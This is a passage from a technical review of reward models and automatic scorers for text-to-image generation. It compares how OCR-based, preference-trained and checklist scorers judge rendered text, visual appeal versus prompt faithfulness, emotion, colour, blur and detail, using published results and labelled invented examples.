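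Zhu and colleagues instead pair requested words with rendered words and sum the normalised edit distances of the pairs. They add 1 for every unmatched word in either text, then divide by the number of words in whichever text has more. The score is 1 minus the result. They score letter shapes separately as 1 − 5Nₐ/N, with a floor of zero, where Nₐ is the number of malformed characters and N is the total. The table applies these rules to a sign that should read "FRESH BREAD". The phrase score is calculated on the assumption that "partial" means edit similarity.

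| Sign in the image | Edit distance | Phrase score | Word pairing | Letter shapes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRESH BREAD | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| FRESH BRAED | 0.82 | 0.35 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| FRESH BREAD SALE | 0.55 | About 0.9 | 0.67 | 1.00 |
| FRESH BREAD, one letter malformed but transcribed as normal | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 |

The same unrequested word lowers the score by almost half under one rule and by a tenth under another. A cleanly rendered misspelling lowers an edit-distance score only slightly but lowers the phrase score a lot, because half of the phrase score depends on an exact match.

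All of this assumes that the transcription is literal. Zhu and colleagues argue that it often is not, because OCR software and general vision-language models use their knowledge of language to correct damaged words. These tools also skip text that is too blurred to read. The score rightly drops when they skip a requested word, but it does not reflect any unrequested gibberish they skip.

Zhu and colleagues asked models to find the malformed characters in generated images. An answer counted as correct if the number found was between 0.7 and about 1.4 times the true number. On whole images with English text, three OCR systems scored zero on F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that accounts for both missed cases and false alarms. GPT-5 scored 0.17, and the best general model scored 0.21. The researchers' two TextPecker models, trained on 1.4 million labeled examples, scored 0.86 and 0.87. The comparison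 favors TextPecker because its test images came from the same process as its training data, and because OCR software is not designed to report malformed letters. The zeros are still a reason to be cautious about using OCR alone as a score.

Text scorers can also rank the same generators differently. Zhu and colleagues tuned one version of Stable Diffusion 3.5 on an OCR score and another on TextPecker's score. The TextPecker version scored higher on the CVTG-2K benchmark's own OCR-based measure (0.596 to 0.513) but lower on TextPecker's measure of the wording (0.593 to 0.671). They attribute the disagreement to OCR overrating malformed text, but that is hard to reconcile with their scores for letter shapes, which were nearly identical for the two versions (0.944 and 0.943).

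An image can reproduce the requested text perfectly and still be poor. *GDRO* (2026) describes a generator that raised its OCR score to 1.0 by making the text dominate the image, which lost detail and matched the rest of the prompt less well.

*VAR RL Done Right* (2026) keeps OCR but uses the software's confidence in each word when judging whether the text is complete. This might catch some distorted letters that don't show up in the transcription. *TextAlign* (2026) replaces OCR with a vision-language model that answers separate questions about the whole image, the words and the letter shapes. Zhu and colleagues' results suggest that the question about letter shapes is the least reliable unless the model has been trained for it, although a yes-or-no question may be easier than counting malformed characters.

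*UltraText Bench* (2026), a benchmark for English and Chinese text, gives examples of automatic scores that were too low or too high. One image received zero for accuracy and completeness even though the requested chat messages were visible, and an image of computer code received full marks despite degraded small characters. *UltraText Bench* says these chosen examples cannot show how common such errors are. Its human evaluation had ten participants, but the paper reports no figure for how well they agreed with the automatic scores.

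Nobody seems to have run a comparable test of preference-trained scorers on misspelt text. The closest evidence is from Hong and colleagues, who tested scorers on 202 pairs of clean and malformed images. HPS did little better than chance. ImageReward did better, scoring the clean image higher in 133 pairs. UnifiedReward, a newer scorer built on a large vision-language model, gave both images the same score in 92 pairs. A wrong letter is usually a smaller visual change than a distorted object, so these scorers may well miss many spelling errors.

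## Visual appeal against faithfulness to the prompt

A scorer that returns a single number combines visual appeal and faithfulness to the prompt. The weight it gives each one determines, for example, whether a beautiful photograph of a shop sign with one wrong letter scores higher than a dull photograph of the correct sign. Nobody chooses these weights directly. They result from training, and for most scorers nobody seems to have measured them.

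### Estimating the hidden weights

A simple model treats the score as a weighted sum:

s(x, p) = α · A(x) + β · F(x, p)

Here A is the appeal of image x, F is its faithfulness to prompt p, and α and β are the hidden weights. Only the ratio of the weights affects rankings, since doubling both leaves the order of the images unchanged. A real scorer may not combine appeal and faithfulness as a simple weighted sum, and its weights may differ from prompt to prompt.

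If people rate a set of images separately for appeal and faithfulness, regressing a reward model's scores on those ratings estimates how much each one contributes to the score. In a hypothetical example, the prompt is "a grainy, badly lit photo of a kitchen" and raters use scales from 1 to 5.

| Image | Appeal | Faithfulness | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| B | 4 | 2 | 10 |
| C | 2 | 4 | 8 |

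Two extra points of appeal add 4 to the score, so α is 2. Two extra points of faithfulness add only 2, so β is 1. A glossy, spotless kitchen (appeal 5, faithfulness 1) therefore scores 11, and a grainy, badly lit one (appeal 1, faithfulness 5) scores 7, so the picture that doesn't match the prompt wins.

The raters for ImageReward and for *Learning Multi-dimensional Human Preference for Text-to-Image Generation*, which introduced MPS, judged faithfulness separately from other qualities, so a regression on their ratings could estimate how much each affects a reward model's score. There appears to be no published regression of PickScore's, HPSv2's or HPSv3's scores on either set of ratings. A rater who likes a picture may also be generous about how well it matches the prompt, and if the two ratings rise together, such a regression can't separate their effects very well.

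Scoring an image against the wrong prompt needs no ratings at all. Su and colleagues isolate the picture-only part of a score by averaging over many prompts, but two prompts are enough for a rough version. Again with invented numbers:

| Image | "a photo of a kitchen" | "a grainy, badly lit photo of a kitchen" |
|---|---|---|
| Glossy kitchen | 12 | 10 |
| Grainy, badly lit kitchen | 5 | 7 |

Both images satisfy the plain prompt, so the glossy kitchen's 7-point lead under that prompt comes from visual appeal. The longer prompt's request for grain and bad light cuts the lead by 4 points, to 3, but it had to cut the lead by more than 7 for the faithful image to score higher. Each lead compares two images under the same prompt, so any offset from the prompt's wording cancels.

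The simplest method is to pair a beautiful unfaithful image with a plain faithful one and count how often the scorer rates the unfaithful one higher. The count shows which quality the scorer tends to favour, but not how heavily it weighs one against the other. A scorer can fail because it gives the prompt little weight, because the two images differ greatly in appeal, or because it can't recognise what the prompt asked for. Making the unfaithful image less attractive in steps until the two scores are equal would show how much appeal offsets the lack of faithfulness.

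### VisionReward's published weights

One scorer has weights that anyone can look up. Xu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *VisionReward*, replaced the single opaque judgment with a checklist of about 60 yes-or-no questions, such as whether the image is clear or the main subject prominent. They fine-tuned a vision-language model to answer the questions and used VQAScore for the one about the prompt. The final score is

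R = Σ wᵢ · [1 if the answer to question i is yes, otherwise 0]

The weights wᵢ come from a logistic regression on 44,000 human-judged pairs, 24,000 from HPDv2 and 20,000 from ImageReward's data. The inputs were the differences between the answers for the two images in each pair. Any weight that became negative was set to zero, and fitting continued. The table adds up the published weights by topic.

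| What the questions ask | Total weight |
|---|---|
| Does the image show the prompt? | 2.354 |
| Is it not empty? | 0.583 |
| Is it rich and not monotonous? (three questions) | 0.311 |
| Is it clear and not blurry? (four) | 0.216 |
| Is the main subject prominent? (two) | 0.201 |
| Is it symmetrical? (two) | 0.171 |
| Are the colours bright and not dark? (two) | 0.153 |
| Does it evoke positive and not negative emotion? (four) | 0.051 |
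| Everything else | 0.558 |

Faithfulness accounts for about half of the total of 4.6. If a prompt asks for a dark, blurred, monotonous picture in ugly colours, an image that matches it fully loses every point for clarity, richness and brightness, plus 0.042 for its colours, or 0.722 in all. If VQAScore's probability enters the sum directly, the faithful image still scores higher when its probability of matching the prompt is at least 0.31 above the prettier image's. That gap seems achievable, though it depends on VQAScore detecting the blur and the gloom.

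A question with a large weight can still have little influence. "Not empty" has the second-largest weight, but it changes few rankings if hardly any images are empty. Individual weights are also less reliable because the questions overlap. Avoiding blur correlates with people's preferences almost as strongly as matching the prompt does (0.284 against 0.297), yet its weight is only 0.065, presumably because other questions capture much of the same information. The weights also come from ordinary prompts judged under two sets of instructions, and HPDv2's instructions usually put quality before alignment.

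Readable weights cost little accuracy. VisionReward predicted people's choices on HPDv2 81.7 per cent of the time, HPSv2 83.3 and MPS 83.5.

MPS also has separate scores, but its overall score is trained separately on raters' overall judgments, not computed as a published sum of the other three. Its paper shows how well appeal and faithfulness each predict people's choices. Plain CLIP similarity picked the preferred image in 54.3 per cent of pairs on ImageReward's data, 71.2 on HPDv2 and 63.7 on the paper's own data. An aesthetic predictor, which never receives the prompt, did so in 57.4, 72.6 and 62.9. A model trained on such choices can therefore predict them better than chance by rewarding looks alone.

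### Asking for what scorers dislike

Guo and colleagues test the conflict most directly, in an ICML 2026 position paper. They wanted prompts that explicitly request qualities most people would call bad. They took 300 random captions from COCO and, for each, sampled two to four of twelve aesthetic dimensions from VisionReward. They then gave a language model, Qwen3-VL-235B, the caption and the guidelines' descriptions of a bad rating on those dimensions, and had it write a new prompt asking for those bad qualities.

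Ten generators each drew one picture from the original caption and one from the rewritten prompt:

- Flux Dev and three relatives: DanceFlux (tuned on HPSv2.1 and CLIP scores), PrefFlux (tuned for following complex prompts) and Flux Krea (tuned to its makers' own taste)
- Stable Diffusion XL and Playground 2.5, a version tuned heavily for aesthetics
- Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium and two tuned versions, one trained on the GenEval benchmark and one on PickScore
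- Google's Nano Banana

Qwen3-VL-235B also judged which picture in each pair followed the rewritten prompt better. Using the same model to write the prompts and grade the results is a slight concern, but its ratings agreed well with human ratings (a weighted kappa of 0.80, where 1 is perfect agreement). Guo and colleagues dropped the ties and had each scorer rate both pictures against the rewritten prompt. The table converts their accuracy figures into error rates, and random guessing would give 50%.

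| Scorer | Pairs in which the less faithful picture scored higher (%) |
|---|---|
| BLIP-L, no preference training | 3.5 |
| CLIP-L, no preference training | 8.7 |
| PickScore | 14.9 |
| HPS | 16.5 |
| ImageReward | 23.8 |
| MPS | 29.4 |
| HPSv2.1 | 43.5 |
| HPSv3 | 61.9 |

HPSv3 did worse than chance. In one pair, the prompt asked for poor lighting, missing background detail and a noisy, low-quality look. HPSv3 scored the picture that ignored these instructions 11.56 and the one that followed them 0.17. If both scores had zero variance, HPSv3's formula would give odds of about 88,000 to 1 that people prefer the unfaithful picture. Two other example pairs have smaller gaps, 14.56 to 11.89 and 10.43 to 6.50.

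HPSv3's failures probably have a cause other than an inability to interpret the prompts. It did far better than PickScore on Su and colleagues' tests of position, yet PickScore was right 85 per cent of the time here. Guo and colleagues draw the same conclusion from CLIP-L and BLIP-L, which have no preference training and found the right picture most often. The order of the preference-trained scorers also roughly fits what their raters were told. Pick-a-Pic's users judged pictures for prompts they had written themselves, whereas HPDv2's raters usually had to put quality first.

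The results for CLIP-L and BLIP-L may overstate their faithfulness, though. The accuracy and F1 figures together imply that the faithful picture was the unconventional one in nearly every pair, so a scorer with a mild lean towards plain pictures would have looked very faithful. Ba, Zhang and colleagues argue in *Enhancing Reward Models for High-quality Image Generation* that CLIP and BLIP have this lean. Scoring the same pairs against the original captions would reveal such a lean. Guo and colleagues did this with ImageReward, HPSv2 and HPSv3, and all three gave the unconventional pictures lower average scores for every generator.

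The test covers only one kind of conflict between visual appeal and faithfulness, in which the prompt itself asks for something unattractive, so it doesn't measure how a scorer weighs the two in general. A scorer that does badly on it might still penalise a beautiful picture that leaves out a dog the prompt asked for.

The generators trained on these scorers give a partial cross-check. In about 64 per cent of cases, DanceFlux's picture from the rewritten prompt followed that prompt no better than its ordinary picture did. The success rate of the Stable Diffusion 3.5 version tuned on PickScore was not significantly lower than its base model's (p = 0.57), which fits PickScore's low error rate. However, its pictures for the rewritten prompts looked more polished, averaging 10.68 on HPSv3 when scored with the original captions, against 6.54 for the base model.

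### Deliberate flaws and real paintings

Generated pictures might all have a polished look that makes them poor examples of deliberate ugliness, so Guo and colleagues also tested real photographs. They used AVA, a collection from photography websites, reasoning that grain or motion blur in such photographs is usually deliberate. A group of AI models searched the collection for photographs with unconventional clarity, colour, lighting, composition, emotion or subject, and wrote two captions for each, one that included the unconventional effect and one that left it out. That left 2,928 photographs. The generator Z-Image Turbo made a clean picture from the caption without the effect, and HPSv3 scored both the photograph and the generated picture against the caption with the effect.

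The clean pictures scored 5.90 points higher on average. The gap was 13.2 points for photographs that looked like degraded film, which is nearly HPSv3's entire usual range. As with the blurred photographs discussed earlier, part of the gap may reflect other differences between photographs and generated images.

Guo and colleagues then scored about 10,000 paintings from LAPIS, an art dataset, using captions written by a vision-language model. The average was 5.86, which would rank tenth of twelve on HPSv3's August 2025 leaderboard of generators, and many paintings scored below zero. Edvard Munch's *The Scream* got 5.23, while good-looking AI images typically get 10 to 15. BLIP scored the paintings 0.996 with their own captions and 0.086 with shuffled ones. Guo and colleagues conclude from this that scorers can identify what a painting shows and still penalise it.

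The leaderboard comparison is weaker than it looks because the generators' averages come from a different set of prompts. A scorer trained only on pairs can give each prompt its own offset, so its scores may not be comparable across prompts. The BLIP check is also weak evidence about HPSv3, which has a different backbone, and about whether any scorer recognises a style as deliberate. Still, a low score for *The Scream* is some evidence against treating HPSv3 as a measure of how good a picture is.

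### Negative emotions

Guo and colleagues claim that scorers are strongly biased against negative emotions, and that optimizing for high scores produces what they call toxic positivity, meaning cheerful pictures that misrepresent what people feel. They generated a happy image with Nano Banana and had it edit the image to show anger, fear or sadness, aiming to keep everything else the same. Each scorer then rated the images against a prompt describing the negative emotion. The table gives the percentage of cases in which the image matching the prompt scored higher.

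| Scorer | Anger | Fear | Sadness |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP | 96 | 79 | 95 |
| HPSv2 | 70 | 64 | 88 |
| ImageReward | 55 | 49 | 77 |
| HPSv3 | 19 | 32 | 44 |

The claim fits HPSv3, which usually scored the happy image higher even when the prompt asked for anger. It is too broad for HPSv2, which chose correctly in most cases, though less often than BLIP. The design also has a flaw, because the happy image was always the original and the negative image always an edit. A scorer that penalises editing, as the LAION predictor and PickScore did in Xu's audit of skin lightness, would therefore appear to be biased against sadness. Comparing the sad edit with a placebo, made by editing the sad face back to a happy one, would separate the two explanations.

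In a second experiment, on generators, Guo and colleagues wrote 30 neutral prompts with a slot for an emotion, filled each slot with four emotions, and had BLIP rate how well the face in each picture showed the requested one. DanceFlux scored 0.61 for happy faces, but 0.27 for angry, 0.33 for fearful and 0.36 for sad ones. Flux Dev, the model it was tuned from, scored about 0.50 for all four. Tuning on HPSv2.1 and CLIP scores therefore seems to have narrowed the range of emotions DanceFlux can show, even though HPSv2 usually recognises negative faces. A scorer that is right in most pairs can still push a generator towards cheerful faces if it scores them higher on average.

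VisionReward's published weights do not support Guo and colleagues' claim that it overemphasises brightness, positivity and prominence. The weights for the three add up to 0.405, under a tenth of the total. Emotion has a weight of 0.051, and the two questions about avoiding negative emotion have no weight.

### The case for attractive defaults

Someone who types "a dog in a park" has said nothing about how the image should look and almost certainly wants a nice picture. On such prompts a large weight on appeal does no harm, because both candidates satisfy the request. HPSv3 also predicts ordinary choices best. Ma and colleagues report 76.9 per cent accuracy on HPDv3's test set, about 11 percentage points above PickScore. If few users ask for grain or gloom, a scorer can fail all of them and still serve most people well. Most blur in generated images is a defect, so a scorer that penalised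 blur too little would let more defects through.

Ba and colleagues go further and argue that scorers give too little weight to appeal. In their account, the cosine behaves roughly like

CLIP(v, t) ≈ I(v; t) / √(I(t) · I(v))

where I(v; t) is the information that image v and text t share, and I(v) and I(t) are the information in each. Adding an elaborate background to a picture of a dog increases I(v) but hardly changes what it shares with "a dog", so the score falls. They argue that PickScore and ImageReward inherit the problem from their backbones, and that tuning a strong generator against such scorers makes its pictures sparse.

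To test this, they had language models elaborate prompts from Pick-a-Pic, generated high-quality images from the results, and compared them with the images people had chosen for the original prompts. CLIP scored the new image higher in only 52.8 per cent of pairs, ImageReward in 58.0 and PickScore in 75.4. But the test assumes that the new image is better. An image made from an elaborated prompt may contain things the user never asked for, and some people would mark it down for that. The argument is also hard to reconcile with Guo and colleagues' result for HPSv3, which clearly does not undervalue polish. HPSv3 has a very different backbone, though, so both findings can be right about the scorers they cover.

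Guo and colleagues accept attractive defaults but object when a default overrides an explicit instruction. They also see a longer-term harm. If a tool keeps returning the pretty version, people may learn to want it, so the tool would align its users to the average taste. They call this "reversed alignment". They also borrow the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen's term "value capture", which describes a simple number, such as a step count or a reward score, replacing the richer value it stood for. They offer no evidence that users' tastes have shifted. They have better support for their practical point that a generator can follow unconventional prompts without giving up conventional appeal, since Nano Banana did both.

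### Separate scores and adjustable weights

Many proposed remedies keep the two judgments apart. Ba and colleagues train one model, ICT, to measure how much of the prompt an image contains, and another, HP, to judge the image alone. ICT's training targets use a capped similarity,

C = min(CLIP(v, t) / θ, 1)

where θ is a threshold, so an image that already contains everything in the prompt loses nothing for extra detail. The final score is ICT × HP. It ranked the elaborated images first in every test pair, which suggests that it may simply recognise them. On pairs that people had actually judged, it was right 66.4 per cent of the time, against 74.8 for PickScore.

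Multiplying the scores also doesn't help a user who wants an ugly picture. If the faithful image gets 1.0 for ICT and 0.2 for HP, and the pretty one gets 0.5 and 0.9, the products are 0.20 and 0.45, so the pretty image still ranks higher. Any fixed rule that always rewards appeal has this problem when the gap in appeal is large enough.

Ban and colleagues likewise combine several scores when they train a generator. They say that their preference score does not explicitly measure whether an image follows the prompt, so they add one score for requested content and another that penalises unwanted additions. In *VisionReward*, Xu and colleagues filter the training pairs, keeping a pair only if one image is at least as good as the other on every dimension. In their test on video, ordinary training lowered the alignment score from 1.733 to 1.697, while training on the filtered pairs raised it to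 1.766. However, the filter discards pairs in which one image is more appealing and the other is more faithful, so a generator trained this way learns little about how to choose between the two qualities.

Other systems let the user set the balance. MPS takes the dimension to be scored as an input. *MIRO* (2025) trains a generator on several reward scores, so a user can change the weight of each score when generating. Choosing images by aesthetic score alone could lower accuracy on GenEval, but accuracy peaked at an aesthetic weight of 0.625. So some weight on aesthetics may accompany correct content, with the two conflicting only above a certain weight.

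A setting still leaves the work to the user, who has usually said in the prompt what they want. A weight that depends on the prompt would do this automatically:

s(x, p) = α(p) · A(x) + β · F(x, p)

with α(p) positive when the prompt is silent about looks and near zero when it asks for something unattractive. None of the scorers in Guo and colleagues' table states such a rule, though HPSv3's network could in principle learn one, because it processes the prompt and the image together.

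Su and colleagues' training pairs, which keep the image fixed and vary the caption, are a more practical approach. They raised accuracy from 62.4 to 68.0 per cent on MJ-Bench's alignment pairs, in which people had judged which of two generated images fits a prompt better. Accuracy on Pick-a-Pic's ordinary choices stayed about the same (63.2 and 63.6 per cent), and generators tuned on scorers trained with and without these pairs got aesthetic scores within about 0.1 of each other. At least in this case, giving more weight to the match with the prompt reduced visual appeal little, if at all.

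Their captions differ in objects, colours, positions and counts but not in blur, gloom or grain, which the same method could also cover. For Guo and colleagues' 2,928 photographs, one could pair the caption that names each effect with one that claims the opposite, such as "sharp and evenly lit" for a blurred night scene. Because the photograph is the same for both captions, a scorer could not lower its training loss by rewarding polish.

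## Colour, contrast, sharpness and resolution

In the tests with deliberately ugly pictures, the polished picture was usually brighter, sharper and more colourful than the other one. People who train generators often assume that scorers reward these properties directly. *AutoRubric-T2I* (2026), for example, warns that a generator may raise its score through brightness, contrast or saturation while ignoring the prompt. *Directly Aligning the Full Diffusion Trajectory with Fine-Grained Human Preference* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2025) says that HPSv2 favours reddish pictures, PickScore purple ones and ImageReward overexposed ones. It presents these as known biases that generators exploit in training, which is weaker evidence than a test on fixed pictures.

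Ban and colleagues randomly varied brightness, contrast and saturation and added pixel noise while training their preference scorer. They kept the vote on each pair the same, so the scorer should learn to depend less on these properties. This is a sensible precaution, but it doesn't measure how much a scorer trained without it depends on them.

### Turning the properties into numbers

CIELAB gives each pixel a lightness L, from 0 to 100, and two colour coordinates, a (green to red) and b (blue to yellow). Most of the properties in this section are simple statistics of these numbers.

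| Property | Measure | Edit that changes it |
|---|---|---|
| Brightness | Mean of L | Add a constant to L |
| Contrast | Standard deviation of L | Stretch L away from its mean |
| Saturation | Mean of √(a² + b²), called chroma | Multiply a and b by a constant |
| Hue | Angle of the point (a, b) | Rotate every (a, b) by the same angle |
| Blur | Width σ, in pixels, of the area averaged around each pixel | Increase σ |
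| Detail | Size of the picture as a JPEG file | Add or remove objects and texture |
| Resolution | Number of pixels | Resize the picture |

An edit can easily change two of these properties at once. Suppose half of a picture's pixels have a lightness of 30 and the other half 70, so its brightness is 50 and its contrast is 20. Multiplying every lightness by 1.2 gives 36 and 84, which raises the brightness to 60 and the contrast to 24. If the score goes up, either change could be the reason. Adding 10 to every lightness instead gives 40 and 80, which raises the brightness to 60 but leaves the contrast at 20.

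### Inpainting models trained on one scorer at a time

In *Follow-Your-Preference*, Shen, Yuan and colleagues (2025) compared nine scorers on brightness and colour in inpainting, the task of filling in a masked part of a picture. They generated 16 fillings for each masked picture, scored them, and paired the highest- and lowest-scoring ones. They then trained the inpainting model on these pairs with direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes the preferred picture more likely and the rejected one less likely. They did this separately for each scorer and for two inpainting models, BrushNet and FLUX.1 Fill.

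A 2025 paper concluded from a set of example pictures that HPSv2 favours bright lighting, complex compositions with rich detail, and vivid colours, while PickScore favours dim lighting, simple compositions and muted colours.

In *Follow-Your-Preference++*, an extension of the same study, Yuan, Shen and colleagues (2026) had both GPT-4 and Qwen3-VL rate the brightness, composition and colour of the pictures from each trained model. The table shows how many points higher the HPSv2-trained model's pictures were rated than the PickScore-trained model's. Most ratings were between 70 and 90.

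| Inpainting model | Rater | Brightness | Composition | Colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BrushNet | GPT-4 | 5.7 | 8.0 | 10.6 |
| BrushNet | Qwen3-VL | 1.2 | 1.8 | 3.0 |
| FLUX.1 Fill | GPT-4 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| FLUX.1 Fill | Qwen3-VL | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.3 |

All twelve gaps have the same sign, so the direction of the difference is fairly convincing. Its size is unconvincing because it depends heavily on the inpainting model and the rater. For FLUX.1 Fill, the gaps are about as small as the expected noise, since GPT-4's overall quality ratings of the untrained model had a standard deviation of about 0.5.

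The comparison also has no row for the models before training, so it shows only that HPSv2 leads to brighter and more colourful pictures than PickScore does. PickScore might have no effect on brightness while HPSv2 raises it. A "brightness" rating could also partly reflect how good the lighting looks. Computing mean lightness and chroma for the same pictures would avoid the rater's bias and noise.

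Training strength may be another confound. In their experiments on the amount of training data, Yuan and colleagues used a learning rate (the size of each training step) 100 times higher for HPSv2 than for PickScore on BrushNet, and 10 times higher on FLUX.1 Fill. If the rated pictures came from those models, part of the gap may exist because the models trained with HPSv2 changed more.

The first experiment used the same settings for every scorer, so it is a cleaner test of whether HPSv2 and PickScore reward opposite image properties. The table shows each scorer's average score on BrushBench, an inpainting benchmark.

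| Inpainting model | Trained on | HPSv2 score | PickScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| BrushNet | Not trained | 27.51 | 22.13 |
| BrushNet | HPSv2 | 27.82 | 22.14 |
| BrushNet | PickScore | 27.32 | 22.25 |
| FLUX.1 Fill | Not trained | 27.48 | 22.33 |
| FLUX.1 Fill | HPSv2 | 27.61 | 22.36 |
| FLUX.1 Fill | PickScore | 27.53 | 22.34 |

On BrushNet, training on PickScore lowered the HPSv2 score, as expected if the two scorers had opposite preferences. On FLUX.1 Fill, training on either scorer raised both scores, and training on HPSv2 raised PickScore slightly more than training on PickScore did. Shen, Yuan and colleagues note that BrushNet's own pictures are vibrant and FLUX.1 Fill's are plain. Both scorers may therefore favour adding colour to a plain picture and differ only in the point at which more colour lowers the score. PickScore would then favour moderate colour rather than muted colour.

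Yuan and colleagues trace the difference between HPSv2 and PickScore to the votes the scorers were trained on. GPT-4 rated 1,000 winning and losing pictures from each dataset. In HPDv2, it rated the winners 1.4 points higher for brightness, 3.6 for composition and 4.1 for colour. In Pick-a-Pic, the gaps were 0.0, 0.2 and −0.2. The HPDv2 gaps fit HPSv2's preference for vivid pictures quite well. But a scorer trained on the Pick-a-Pic votes would learn to ignore brightness and colour, so those votes don't explain why PickScore would prefer dim and muted pictures.

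### Does added detail lower the score?

The inpainting studies suggest that HPSv2 gives higher scores to detailed pictures. Ba and colleagues (ICCV 2025) argue the opposite, as described earlier. They say that scorers built on CLIP and BLIP give a picture a lower score for detail that the prompt does not specify. In their formula, I(v; t) / √(I(t) · I(v)), such detail raises only I(v), which lowers the score. As an invented example, suppose the prompt contains 10 units of information and a picture shares 8 of them. With 8 further units of its own, the picture scores 8 / √(10 × 16), or 0.63. With 24 further units, it scores 8 / √(10 × 32), or 0.45.

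Ba and colleagues' results are a good test of the size of the effect. They used Stable Diffusion 3.5 Turbo to generate images from simple prompts and from elaborated versions of them. The first two columns of figures give the average scores. The last column adds HPSv2 and the LAION predictor to the earlier comparison between images from elaborated prompts and the images people had chosen for the simple prompts.

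| Scorer | Simple prompt | Elaborated prompt | Elaborated picture preferred (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.340 | 0.326 | 52.8 |
| ImageReward | 0.955 | 0.914 | 58.0 |
| HPSv2 | 0.277 | 0.276 | 71.6 |
| PickScore | 22.034 | 22.012 | 75.4 |
| LAION predictor | 6.555 | 6.780 | 77.8 |

Average scores fell for four of the five scorers, as the explanation predicts, but the drops were small for the preference-trained ones. PickScore's drop of 0.022 corresponds to a 50.5 per cent chance that a person would pick the simpler picture. CLIP's drop of 0.014 matters more because it is about a sixth of the gap between the best and worst of the six generators compared in *ImageReward*.

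In the last column, by contrast, all five scorers chose the elaborated picture more than half the time, which suggests that they do not mark detail down. However, the earlier pictures came from older generators, so the elaborated ones may have won because they were better drawn.

The LAION predictor, which uses CLIP's image vector but no prompt, gave the elaborated pictures a higher average score. CLIP's image network therefore registers whatever makes those pictures attractive, and the loss probably arises when a scorer compares the image vector with the text. But added detail need not be the cause, because a picture drawn from a longer prompt may show the short prompt less clearly, which would also lower the cosine.

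Ba and colleagues' measurements offer little support for their claim that tuning on these scorers makes pictures sparse. Their JPEG-based index of detail fell from 313 to 280 when they tuned the generator on CLIP. But that training collapsed, and the generator's average GenEval score dropped from 0.69 to 0.13, so the lower index may reflect broken pictures. The comparison leaves out generators tuned on PickScore, HPSv2 or ImageReward, the scorers people normally use for this.

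According to Ba and colleagues, tuning on HPSv2 improved the tone of the generators' pictures but added little detail, whereas tuning on PickScore added detail and distorted style and colour. GenEval results support the point about colour, since accuracy on colours fell from 0.80 to 0.74 after tuning on PickScore and was 0.81 after tuning on HPSv2. The inpainting studies reached the opposite conclusion about detail. Both groups judged detail by eye, using pictures from different generators, so neither observation is much evidence about the scorers in general.

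People seem to like the richer pictures. In Ba and colleagues' user study, ten annotators compared pictures for 300 prompts. They preferred the generator tuned on HP, a new image-only scorer trained to favour elaborate pictures, to the one tuned on PickScore in 61.7 per cent of comparisons.

Shen, Li and colleagues provide a separate check. They tuned the generator FLUX.1-dev for realism and fine texture, and the share of pictures that people rated excellent overall rose from 5.3 to 29.4 per cent. The average HPSv2.1 score stayed at 0.289, and ImageReward's moved only from 1.115 to 1.118. Despite its reputation for favouring smooth, simple pictures, PickScore rose from 22.67 to 23.04, which corresponds to a predicted 59 per cent chance that a person would prefer the new picture. So HPSv2.1 and ImageReward largely did not reflect an improvement that was obvious to people. This does not support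 Ba and colleagues' claim, which would require the better pictures to score lower.

### Blur and hue on real photographs

Blurring a fixed image to remove detail is a cleaner test of Ba and colleagues' explanation. If unrequested detail lowers the score, blurring should raise it, and most of all for a prompt as short as "a photo", which specifies almost no detail.

Xu's blur test used 210 real faces. Half of the blur series applied a Gaussian blur with σ up to 3 pixels, and the other half shrank the picture and enlarged it again. A separate series rotated every hue by up to 30 degrees either way without changing lightness. The table gives Xu's fidelity index, in which a positive number is a penalty for the edit.

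| Scorer | Blur | Hue rotation |
|---|---|---|
| LAION predictor | +0.436 | +0.032 |
| PickScore | −0.354 | +0.095 |
| ImageReward | +0.162 | −0.040 |
| HPSv2 | −0.0132 | −0.0039 |

The LAION predictor's penalty for a 3-pixel blur is 5.9 times its penalty for a 15-unit shift in skin lightness (confidence interval 4.8 to 7.8). Blur and lightness have no common unit, so this ratio does not show that sharpness matters six times as much as lightness. A weaker blur would give a smaller ratio.

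PickScore's scores rose once σ reached about 2, in both halves of the blur series. If Xu left PickScore on its usual scale, a gain of 0.354 corresponds to a prediction that 59 per cent of people would prefer the softened face. The rise agrees with Shen, Li and colleagues' remark that smooth pictures with little detail tend to score higher. Softening may raise scores by hiding noise and compression marks in the photographs, which a test on very clean originals could check.

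HPSv2 also seems to give noticeably higher scores to blurred faces, although Xu describes it as penalising nothing and treats its effects as negligible. Blurring raises the score by 0.013, which is about one and a half standard deviations of the scores for Mannering and colleagues' generated faces. This comparison is rough because those scores came from HPSv2.1 and from different faces.

Ba and colleagues' explanation therefore predicts the right direction for PickScore and HPSv2 but the wrong one for ImageReward, which is built on BLIP and gives blurred images lower scores. The fit is loose even for PickScore, because the formula predicts that scores rise steadily as detail disappears, whereas PickScore's rise only after strong blur. Blurring is also an incomplete test, since it removes texture but leaves an elaborate background in place.

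ImageReward's gain from hue rotation is small but clearly different from zero (the interval for the index is −0.055 to −0.026). A gain of 0.04 corresponds to a predicted 51 per cent chance that people will pick the rotated picture.

The hue index cannot test the claim that HPSv2 favours red and PickScore favours purple, because it averages the two directions of rotation. For example, a skin pixel with a = 15 and b = 15 is orange, with a hue of 45 degrees. Rotating its hue by +30 degrees makes it yellower (a = 5.5, b = 20.5), and rotating it by −30 degrees makes it pinker (a = 20.5, b = 5.5). A scorer that rewarded the pinker version and penalised the yellower one equally would have an index of zero. Xu's asymmetry measure, applied to the hue series, would show such a preference.

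### What survives resizing

Scorers can only respond to detail that reaches their network. HPSv2 takes 224 by 224 pixel images, and PickScore, which shares its backbone, presumably does too. The LAION predictor uses CLIP and ImageReward uses BLIP, both of which normally run at the same size. HPSv3's backbone, Qwen2-VL, accepts images of various sizes, so its input size depends on its configuration.

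When a picture is reduced from 1,024 pixels across to 224, each new pixel spans about 4.6 of the original ones. Black and white stripes 2 pixels wide become almost uniform grey, because each new pixel covers both colours. Individual hairs, skin pores and fabric weave largely disappear in the same way. A 2,048-pixel version of the same picture becomes nearly the same 224-pixel input, so it should get nearly the same score.

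At this input size, a scorer can't reward fine detail in a large picture or penalise its absence, though it can reward coarse detail such as a crowded background. This may explain some of the smoothness in images from generators tuned on these scorers, even if smoothness itself doesn't raise the scores.

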